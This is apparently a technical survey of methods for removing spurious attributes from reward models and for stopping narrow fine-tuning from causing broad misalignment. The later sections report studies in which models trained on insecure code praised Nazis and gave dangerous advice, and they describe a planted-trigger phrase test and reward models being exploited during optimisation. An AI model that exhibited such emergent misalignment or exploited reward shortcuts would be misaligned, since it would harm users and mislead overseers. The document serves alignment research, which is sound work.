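A bonus of this size can have a large effect on the language model. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. If nothing else in the reward depended on structure, a model that initially wrote lists in 20% of its answers would then write them in over 99%. Real training usually stops well short of this solution, but a mild preference in the data can still become a feature of nearly every answer.

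### What people choose when one attribute changes

Good answers may be structured more often, so the 65.5% doesn't show how much annotators value structure for its own sake. To separate the effect of structure from that of quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs that differ mainly in one attribute. The attributes were length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data, scored the same pairs.

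The reward models disagreed with the human majority, which the study calls miscalibration, on 39.4% of pairs. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of an attribute (an average correlation of −0.12), while the models were more likely to (+0.36). People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models chose it in 47.5%.

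Structure was different. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about equally often. If a single bonus explained those votes, it would be $\ln(0.895/0.105) \approx 2.1$, more than three times the bonus that the training data suggest. On these short questions, at least, the preference for lists is mostly one that people share. (The published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, since the two versions would otherwise hardly have differed in structure.)

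Some disagreement is unavoidable because the annotators often disagreed with each other. A model can also prefer an attribute as often as people do but in the wrong pairs. For example, the reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of those pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, which is a reason for caution about any method graded by a language model.

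### Training the model to reject the attribute

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, plus 250 ordinary pairs for structure and for jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models, hardly changed.

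The averages combine two clear successes with three uncertain results:

| Attribute | Change in how often models prefer it (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

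(The intervals treat the scores before and after training as separate samples. They come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower ones.)

The recipe explains why the results in the last two rows moved in the wrong direction. The answer with the attribute loses in every new pair, so the model learns to penalize the attribute rather than ignore it. That helps when the model rewards the attribute more than people do. The models didn't over-reward structure or sycophancy to begin with, and Bharadwaj and colleagues call the result overcorrection. The losing answer was also the worse one before GPT-4o edited it, so the pair doesn't isolate the attribute. Adding the attribute to the chosen answer in an equal number of pairs, while still labeling that answer as preferred, would teach the model to ignore it.

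A single model trained on the length, jargon and vagueness pairs together did about as well as models trained on each separately. It preferred longer answers in 45.2% of pairs and jargon in just over 23%, both closer to the human rates, and its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Because nobody can list every attribute that a reward model might exploit, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, define an artefact as anything about two answers that doesn't depend on the prompt. In their causal graph, the prompt and both answers determine a contextual signal $S$, which measures how well each answer meets the request, while the answers alone determine the artefact $A$. $S$ and $A$ may both affect the preference, and the aim is to remove the effect of $A$. They prove that ordinary data can't always show whether $A$ has an effect, because $S$ and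 $A$ may be perfectly correlated, which is another case of the overlap problem.

Their method borrows the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts, which gives six answers for each prompt and 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight pair one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one. The prompt's own answer wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
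- Six pair two borrowed answers. These are ties, with a target probability of 0.5.

The borrowed answers come from the same pool as the others, so a structured answer wins about as often as it loses in the 14 new pairs. If all 15 pairs are equally likely to have exactly one structured answer, that answer's win rate falls from 65.5% to 51.0%, and the bonus for structure in a model given only structure falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2, which expanded the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

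They then used the reward models to choose training pairs for DPO, starting from Gemma-2-9B.

| Reward model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, which corrects only for length | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Most of the improvement comes from shorter answers of about the same quality, since the unadjusted win rate rose by only two points. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, RRM raised the score from 7.27 to 8.31, but ODIN reached 8.39 and RRM without ties reached 8.44, so the ties seem to add little. In another test, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen training answers. When the reward models then picked the best of several answers, RRM was less likely than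 the ordinary model to pick one with the phrase.

### Editing the attributes that should matter

CROME, the method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, relies on a list of good qualities instead of a list of bad ones. Its causal graph divides an answer into causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and format. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The method has four steps:

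1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the causal attributes.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. The better version wins.
3. The software attaches some of the original and edited pairs to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and training keeps those on which it is wrong or uncertain.

Nobody edits a spurious attribute directly. The ties are meant to deal with side effects of the edits in step 2. If a clearer answer is also longer, the model could learn to reward the length. Under an unrelated question neither clarity nor length should help, so the pair becomes a tie. The loss for a tie with score difference $\Delta$ is

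$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. Training adds this to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. (The published total has an extra minus sign, which would push tied scores apart.)

Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME by sampling up to 32 answers per prompt and letting each reward model choose one, rather than by training a language model on CROME's rewards. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice to RRM's in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, with the rest tied. CROME's choices for harmful prompts were also less often harmful, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was similar to the other models'.

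Part of this advantage may come from what Gemini has learned about good answers, rather than from the causal design. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B made the edits instead, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Comparing CROME with a reward model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs labeled by Gemini would separate the two effects. CROME's theoretical guarantee assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones, so it doesn't cover cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

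A reward model trained with RRM or CROME can fit the new off-topic pairs and still keep its bonus for structure. For example, a model could give an on-topic answer 10 points, plus another 0.64 if it is structured, and give off-topic answers no points. It would rank every on-topic answer above every off-topic one and score all off-topic answers equally, so it would fit those pairs almost perfectly. But when both answers are on topic, as they nearly always are in use, a structured answer would still get the full bonus. The new pairs therefore need not remove the arrow from artefact to preference, although Liu and colleagues say that their data do.

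In practice, the methods reduce reliance on artefacts, as the shorter answers and the planted phrase show. This is probably because a network doesn't learn a separate rule about structure for on-topic answers, so what it learns from the borrowed answers also applies to on-topic ones. Srivastava and colleagues also found that every kind of tie they tried improved on the edits alone. The kind that did best on reworded answers keeps the original question, rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one, and labels the two as a tie, which does penalise an on-topic bonus.

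### Splitting the representation

CausalRM works on the network's internal representation instead of the data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, encode each answer as two vectors, $z^c$ for the causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. Only $z^c$ determines the reward. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{KL}}^{nc} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

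The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, computed from $z^c$. The two KL terms limit how much information each vector can hold, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two vectors together to reproduce the original representation. The last term uses a second predictor, which predicts the preference from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of this predictor's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove information about the preference from $z^{nc}$.

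This loss sorts information by whether it predicts the preference, so it does not distinguish a cause of the preference from a spurious attribute that also predicts it. If annotators chose structured answers 65.5% of the time, the first term rewards keeping structure in $z^c$, and the last term pushes it out of $z^{nc}$.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time, so a reward model that used only the phrase would learn to add 2.8 to the reward for it. In the test data, 30% of both chosen and rejected answers had the phrase. Accuracy was lower than with clean training and test data by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM (which limits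 information without splitting it) and 1.7 for CausalRM. The limit on information probably accounts for much of CausalRM's advantage over the ordinary model, since InfoRM has the same limit, but the causal argument doesn't explain the rest.

Yang and colleagues also trained language models on the rewards using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how often the resulting 7-billion-parameter models gave the correct final answer to maths problems.

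| Reward model | Two familiar test sets | Five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

These answers are right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. GoalRM, which learns representations that distinguish good answers from bad ones without a causal split, achieved most of the same gain. InfoRM's accuracy as a reward model was within two points of the ordinary reward model's, yet it collapsed during training: its rewards kept rising while the language model's answers got worse. Accuracy on fixed pairs can therefore miss faults that emerge when a language model is optimised against the reward model.

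On open-ended dialogue, Qwen3-Max rated the model trained with CausalRM better in 54.8% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model better in 12.1%. This is weaker evidence than the maths results, because language-model judges strongly favoured sycophantic responses in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests.

If the practitioner can name the attribute, a more direct penalty is available. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, maximise

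$$I(\text{preference};\, \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the same quantity as the information gain in ICD, and $b$ is the named attribute, such as which answer is longer. Unlike a penalty on the correlation coefficient, it also covers relationships that aren't linear. But it has the same drawback as the independence penalties for classifiers: if better answers tend to be longer, bringing the second term to zero would require the reward model to mark longer answers down.

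### Rewarding answers that reveal the prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen a good signal instead of weakening bad ones. In their causal graph, the intention behind the prompt and an unrelated artefact together produce the answer. If an answer serves the intention, it should be possible to infer the prompt from it.

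Their method, CARP, trains a decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The decoder takes a numerical representation of an answer and predicts that of the prompt. Since the four answers share an intention but differ in style, it should learn to use what they have in common. Its squared error $s$ is lower when the answer matches the prompt better. The reward model then trains with the loss

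$$-\ln\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers and $k$ sets the strength.

Lu and colleagues show that a model minimising this loss learns the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. They conclude that CARP removes artefacts as a confounder. But if the ordinary reward includes a bonus of 0.64 for structure and the error does not depend on structure, the new reward keeps the bonus. CARP can offset only artefacts that make the prompt harder to recover.

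Some artefacts apparently do affect the decoder's error, contrary to the theory. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 300 answers to be longer or more sycophantic without changing the facts, and the error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases. If the error depended only on the intention, it would have been lower for the original about half the time. The error therefore works as a penalty on padding and flattery. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers, so it adds something that the preference labels don't contain.

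The effect on the answers selected was small. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, the unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%, and average length fell from 1,667 characters to 1,611. The effect was clearer on pairs of answers rewritten to differ in only one way. An ordinary reward model favoured one length over the other in about three quarters of pairs, while CARP's choices were almost evenly split. CARP also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of pairs, up from 50.0%. Lu and colleagues did not train a language model on the rewards.

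Safety data is difficult for CARP because a good refusal may reveal little about the harmful request. CARP therefore switches off the extra term when the chosen answer's error is much higher than the rejected one's, which affected about 7% of the training data. Accuracy on safety pairs still fell.

### RewardBench results across studies

RRM, CROME and CARP have all been evaluated on RewardBench with Gemma-2-9B as the base model, and the two later studies also retrained RRM on their own data.

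| Study and method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Liu and colleagues: RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: CROME | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
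| Lu and colleagues: ordinary | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Lu and colleagues: RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 84.4% |
| Lu and colleagues: CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

RRM consistently improves accuracy only on hard chat questions. It raised safety accuracy by 5 points in the first study but lowered it by 3 and 9 points in the other two, and its effect on reasoning ranged from −4 to +9 points. The training data differ between studies, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to another type of reward model. A method's effect evidently depends on which shortcuts the training data contain, so teams should test a method on their own data before adopting it.

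Lu and colleagues' headline result, a rise from 83.22% to 86.83%, uses an average weighted by category size. With equal weights, as in the table, CARP's gain is 2.3 points instead of 3.6. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, RRM beat CARP by a point on the weighted average and lost by a point on the unweighted one. All these base models, even those in the 2026 studies, date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

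### What preference data would have to show

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when preference data can reveal what people would choose between answers that they haven't seen. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, and the label as its outcome. Let $L(x; y, y')$ be 1 if a labeller would prefer $y$ to $y'$ as an answer to $x$. Then

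$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, Y' = y']$$

holds under three assumptions. The recorded label must be the one the labeller would give to that prompt and pair. The other two are the familiar requirements of no confounding and overlap: the reasons people see particular prompts and answers must be unrelated to their preferences, and every combination of prompt and answers must be possible.

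Overlap cannot realistically hold for whole texts, because nearly every text is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and length, determines the reward. Overlap then requires only that every combination of these features occur. Ordinary data come close to violating even this weaker condition, since complete answers are rarely short.

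They tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, varied the correlation between the two in the training data, and tested on pairs where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% with no correlation in training, 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6 (close to UltraFeedback's natural 0.63), and 57.8% with 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed most of the problem. Both attributes are genuine parts of the true reward, so a reward model can go wrong even without a superficial cue such as length.

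Confounding arises when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask more technical questions and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that people in general want jargon in answers to medical questions, though patients might not.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a correlation between labeling goal and prompt type with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, where one group of prompts had labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They used a version with artificial labels for the missing combinations and gave the models the applicable goal as an input. When goal and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three models scored below 55% on the combinations they had not seen. Adding even some of those combinations to the training data helped every model. Separate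 outputs for the two goals and an adversary that stopped the shared representation from revealing the goal also helped, but no change of architecture made up for a complete lack of overlap between the goals' prompt types.

They therefore recommend changing how people collect the data:

- Assigning prompts to labellers at random removes the link between what people ask and what they like.
- Recording each labeller's goal or background makes it possible to adjust for it where random assignment is impractical.
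- Asking for a short reason with each choice helps to show which feature mattered.
- Changing chosen features of the answers on purpose, especially where the model is uncertain, supplies the combinations that are otherwise rare.

Random assignment alone would not separate completeness from length, because the two would still occur together in the answers. Separating them requires the edited answers described in the last recommendation and people to judge those answers.

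### When people want the list

Every method here relies on a judgement about what should count towards the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues name five spurious attributes, and Li and colleagues must also name theirs. CROME has a language model decide what should count. RRM treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, so it treats a polite answer and a rude one as tied if both are off topic, although most people would prefer politeness almost anywhere. CausalRM doesn't need a list of attributes because it relies on the annotators' choices, including any flaws in them. CARP assumes that the prompt can be inferred from a good answer.

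Classifying an attribute as spurious or legitimate for every task is also often wrong, because its value depends on the task. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that people want conciseness more in a summary than in creative writing. UNMASK's lists for RewardBench2 likewise differed between subsets. A reward model that ignored length on every task would misjudge both summaries and stories, as would one that applied the average preference to both.

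A better target is the effect on people's choices, estimated separately for each kind of task. Bharadwaj and colleagues' votes provide a rough estimate for short questions. Assuming each attribute adds a fixed bonus to an answer's score, the bonuses would be about +2.1 for structure, −0.7 for length and −1.3 for jargon, and training could move the reward model towards those values instead of zero. The figure for length measures the effect of padding that GPT-4o added when told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, so it shouldn't be used to penalise answers that are longer because they contain more. Their labels also record whether each question called for a list, which would allow separate targets for structure.

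The main obstacle is the number of judgements needed. Estimating how often people prefer one version, with a margin of error of five percentage points, takes about 385 pairs. Covering five attributes and ten kinds of task, with three votes per pair, would take roughly 58,000 judgements and cost $58,000 at the $1 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid.

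## Stopping narrow fine-tuning from changing unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mention. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests that the assistant answers with insecure code, without any warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

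### The persona as a spurious attribute

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who treat the curator's intent as the confounder, describe this as a spurious correlation between a task (writing vulnerable code) and a persona (a malicious programmer who hides the flaws). The persona can spread to other subjects because a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on which persona $p$ it adopts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

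Suppose a model adopts a malicious persona 0.1% of the time, and that persona answers a question about money harmfully 60% of the time. If fine-tuning on code raises the probability of adopting the persona to 20% for every prompt, the rate of harmful answers about money rises from 0.06% to 12%.

Reweighting can't break this correlation, because the data has no examples of vulnerable code without the malicious persona. Betley and colleagues created such examples in a control dataset, where users ask for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the control dataset didn't either, so the insecure code alone can't explain the broad misalignment.

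The control is an imperfect intervention because changing the request also changes the task. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is different from slipping flaws into a program that someone intends to use. Deceiving the user may be part of the original task rather than a separate attribute.

Later tests also weakened the contrast between the educational and insecure data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational versions gave misaligned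 answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as the insecure ones (1.8% to 5.2%). Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the misalignment effect itself appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models.

Nadaf provides more direct evidence that a persona can cause the behaviour. He gave the Qwen model, before any fine-tuning, identical answers preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activations differed. When he added increasing amounts of this difference to the same model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

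The methods below use the causal account, but none of them estimates an attribute's effect from counterfactual data. They therefore have no measured effect to use as a training target, and rely instead on the judgement that the fine-tuned model should not acquire the persona.

### How GRASP works

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), looks for the persona in the model's weights without anyone having to name it. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $\Delta W$ to add to it. Singular value decomposition writes the correction as a sum:

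$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term detects one pattern $v$ in the matrix's input and adds one pattern $u$ to its output, with strength $\sigma$. GRASP has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the data in the ordinary way.
2. For each corrected matrix, save the strongest pair, $u_1$ and $v_1$, and discard everything else from this run.
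3. Start again from the pretrained model. At every training step, compute the gradient $g$ for each matrix and subtract its component along the saved pair:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\,u_1 v_1^\top.$$

For example, suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, and the saved pair corresponds to the first row and first column. The component to subtract is then the top-left entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

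The 1 in the top row remains, so training can still teach the model to produce the first output pattern in response to the second input pattern. But it can't strengthen the link between the first input pattern and the first output pattern.

GRASP tries to hold an attribute's effect at its level in the pretrained model, rather than removing the effect or matching it to an estimate. If the pretrained model already relied on a shortcut, GRASP would preserve that reliance.

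Most optimisers rescale gradients before using them, which could reintroduce some of the blocked component. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in a model trained on bad medical advice. The blocked component averaged 72% of the correction's size after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5% after GRASP.

### The assumptions behind the two theorems

The theory treats each example's gradient as the sum of a persona part and a task part, and makes three assumptions about them:

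- **The persona is coherent.** Its part of the gradient points in the same direction in every example and varies only in strength.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient is spread about evenly over many directions, and the rest is noise that averages out.
- **The persona is surprising.** The pretrained model doesn't expect it to accompany the task, so it produces a much stronger average gradient than the task does.

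The first theorem concerns how well the saved pair matches the persona's true direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Let $a$ be the average strength of the persona part, $m$ the size of the average task gradient and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. The match is at least

$$1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}},$$

minus a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the persona is five times as strong as the task and the task has 16 directions, this gives 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9. If the two are equally strong, it gives only 0.5.

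According to the second theorem, subtracting the saved component removes nearly all of the persona from later gradients, but at most about $1/\sqrt{r}$ of the average task gradient, which is a quarter in this example.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which is close to assuming the conclusion. If the persona produces by far the strongest consistent signal, we would expect the strongest direction in the weights to represent it. But a signal can be strong, consistent and surprising without being unwanted. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on varied questions whose answers are all in an unusual file format. The format fits all three assumptions, so GRASP could block what the company wanted to teach.

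Nadaf's measurements also cast some doubt on this assumption. He compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational. The insecure framing pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% harder. If the malicious persona dominated the gradient, one would expect a larger difference. But the two framings didn't lead to clearly different behaviour in this model, so the assumption may hold better in other models.

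### Insecure code, bad medical advice and finance posts

The main experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the insecure code. One comparison method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes a labelled concept from the model's activations during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). The "labelled direction" rows use GRASP's gradient projection, but with a direction found by comparing answers a judge had labelled aligned or misaligned.

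| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | Misaligned answers, raw | Vulnerable code on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass through the data | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
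| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The last column counts vulnerable code as a success because the model was fine-tuned to write it. The original model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, and GRASP kept 97% of the increase over that baseline after three passes.

The two misalignment columns differ so much because the raw score includes incoherent answers and code. Much of the 59.1% therefore probably comes from broken or irrelevant replies to ordinary questions, and the 4.0% is a better measure of misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. The zeros also come from 800 answers to eight questions, so they are weak evidence about other questions.

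The comparison with CAFT is somewhat unclear. GRASP's task score was between those of the two CAFT versions after two passes, and exceeded both only after the third. The CAFT figures probably come from Casademunt and colleagues' own training runs, since they lack a raw score.

In the second experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 20 answers to about four. The model's medical answers followed the flawed style of the training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, with both scoring 2.28 out of 5. Removing the same directions from the activations during training gave a higher style score than GRASP (2.85) but more misalignment (1.3%). Removing them only when the model was in use gave less misalignment than GRASP (0.3%),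 but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

The third experiment used a more ordinary dataset. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 finance posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They then measured how far its answers on topics such as immigration and gun control leaned right.

| Model | Lean on unrelated topics | Change | Quality of financial answers (0–5) |
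|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | – | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Directions removed from activations in training | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Directions removed from activations in use | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP more than halved the drift and gave better financial answers than the other fine-tuned models. But the original model did better on both measures, so a practitioner would have done best not to fine-tune on these posts. The judge's scale runs from 0 for a left-leaning answer to 1 for a right-leaning one, with 0.5 for a neutral or mixed answer. If the table uses that scale, ordinary fine-tuning moved a left-leaning model almost to the midpoint, and GRASP kept more of the original slant. GRASP can prevent a change in political lean, but it has no standard for what the lean should be.

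### Removing the concept from activations

CAFT is less selective than GRASP. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 2) and the first number represents the unwanted concept. CAFT changes the output to (0, 2) at every training step, whether the 3 comes from the new data or from the pretrained model. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the model may need the concept for legitimate reasons. For instance, explaining computer security requires some representation of what attackers want.

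Nadaf ran a similar intervention with persona directions he had extracted before fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when he removed random directions. The model's score for learning the narrow behaviour also fell, from 0.902 to zero. This drop may not support the objection, because Nadaf points out that the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any method that made the answers more aligned would have lowered it. The medical experiment above also shows that removing a direction from activations need not harm the narrow task.

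Models can also learn to work around such constraints. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) discouraged a model from strengthening a few internal features that control misaligned behaviour. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Misalignment also rose with the labelled direction in the table above, from 0.6% to 3.3% on the second pass. GRASP showed no such rise within three passes.

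### Is the dominant direction the spurious one?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give two arguments that GRASP's strongest direction represents the persona. One is the gap between the first singular value and the rest. In the medical model, the first singular value accounted for 60% of the variance in the average correction and was 2.3 times as large as the second, while the later ones declined smoothly. This shows that one direction dominates the correction, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the persona.

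Their other argument is that if the direction had represented the task, blocking it would have destroyed task performance. But after two passes, GRASP's task score was nearly eight points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's. The model may have recovered on the third pass by learning the rest of the task through other directions.

Blocking a random direction, or the second-strongest one, would show how much the choice of direction matters. GRASP also needs a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning stopped early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learn the task before they become misaligned. In most cases, early stopping avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

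Nadaf tested two other constraints on weight changes. Blocking his persona directions in the gradient left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the block. This doesn't test GRASP directly, because the directions came from activations, and fine-tuning changes the weights mostly along other directions. He also took eight directions from the weight changes of three models that were already misaligned, and stopped a new model's weights from changing along them during training. This is closer to GRASP, but misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP may do better because it finds a separate direction for each matrix from the same data, but the result is still a reason to test it on more models.

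Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found what looks like the opposite. In the models they tested, the strongest components of the weight changes from fine-tuning seem to represent the task, and the weakest ones the shortcut. They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification datasets, including CivilComments and MNLI. They then applied singular value decomposition to the weight changes and deleted the weakest 80% to 95% of the components, without retraining. This shrank the accuracy gap between groups that follow the shortcut and groups that break it by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. (The abstract mentions a reduction of "up to 5×", but 68% is about threefold.) Deleting the strongest components instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap closed.

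| | GRASP | *Shortcuts in the Tail* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | To write text | To classify text |
| What training changes | Low-rank corrections (LoRA) | All the weights |
| Unwanted signal | Present in all or most examples | Mostly a partial correlation |
| Singular values | One dominates | Spread widely |
| Intervention | Block the strongest direction and retrain | Delete the weakest directions after training |

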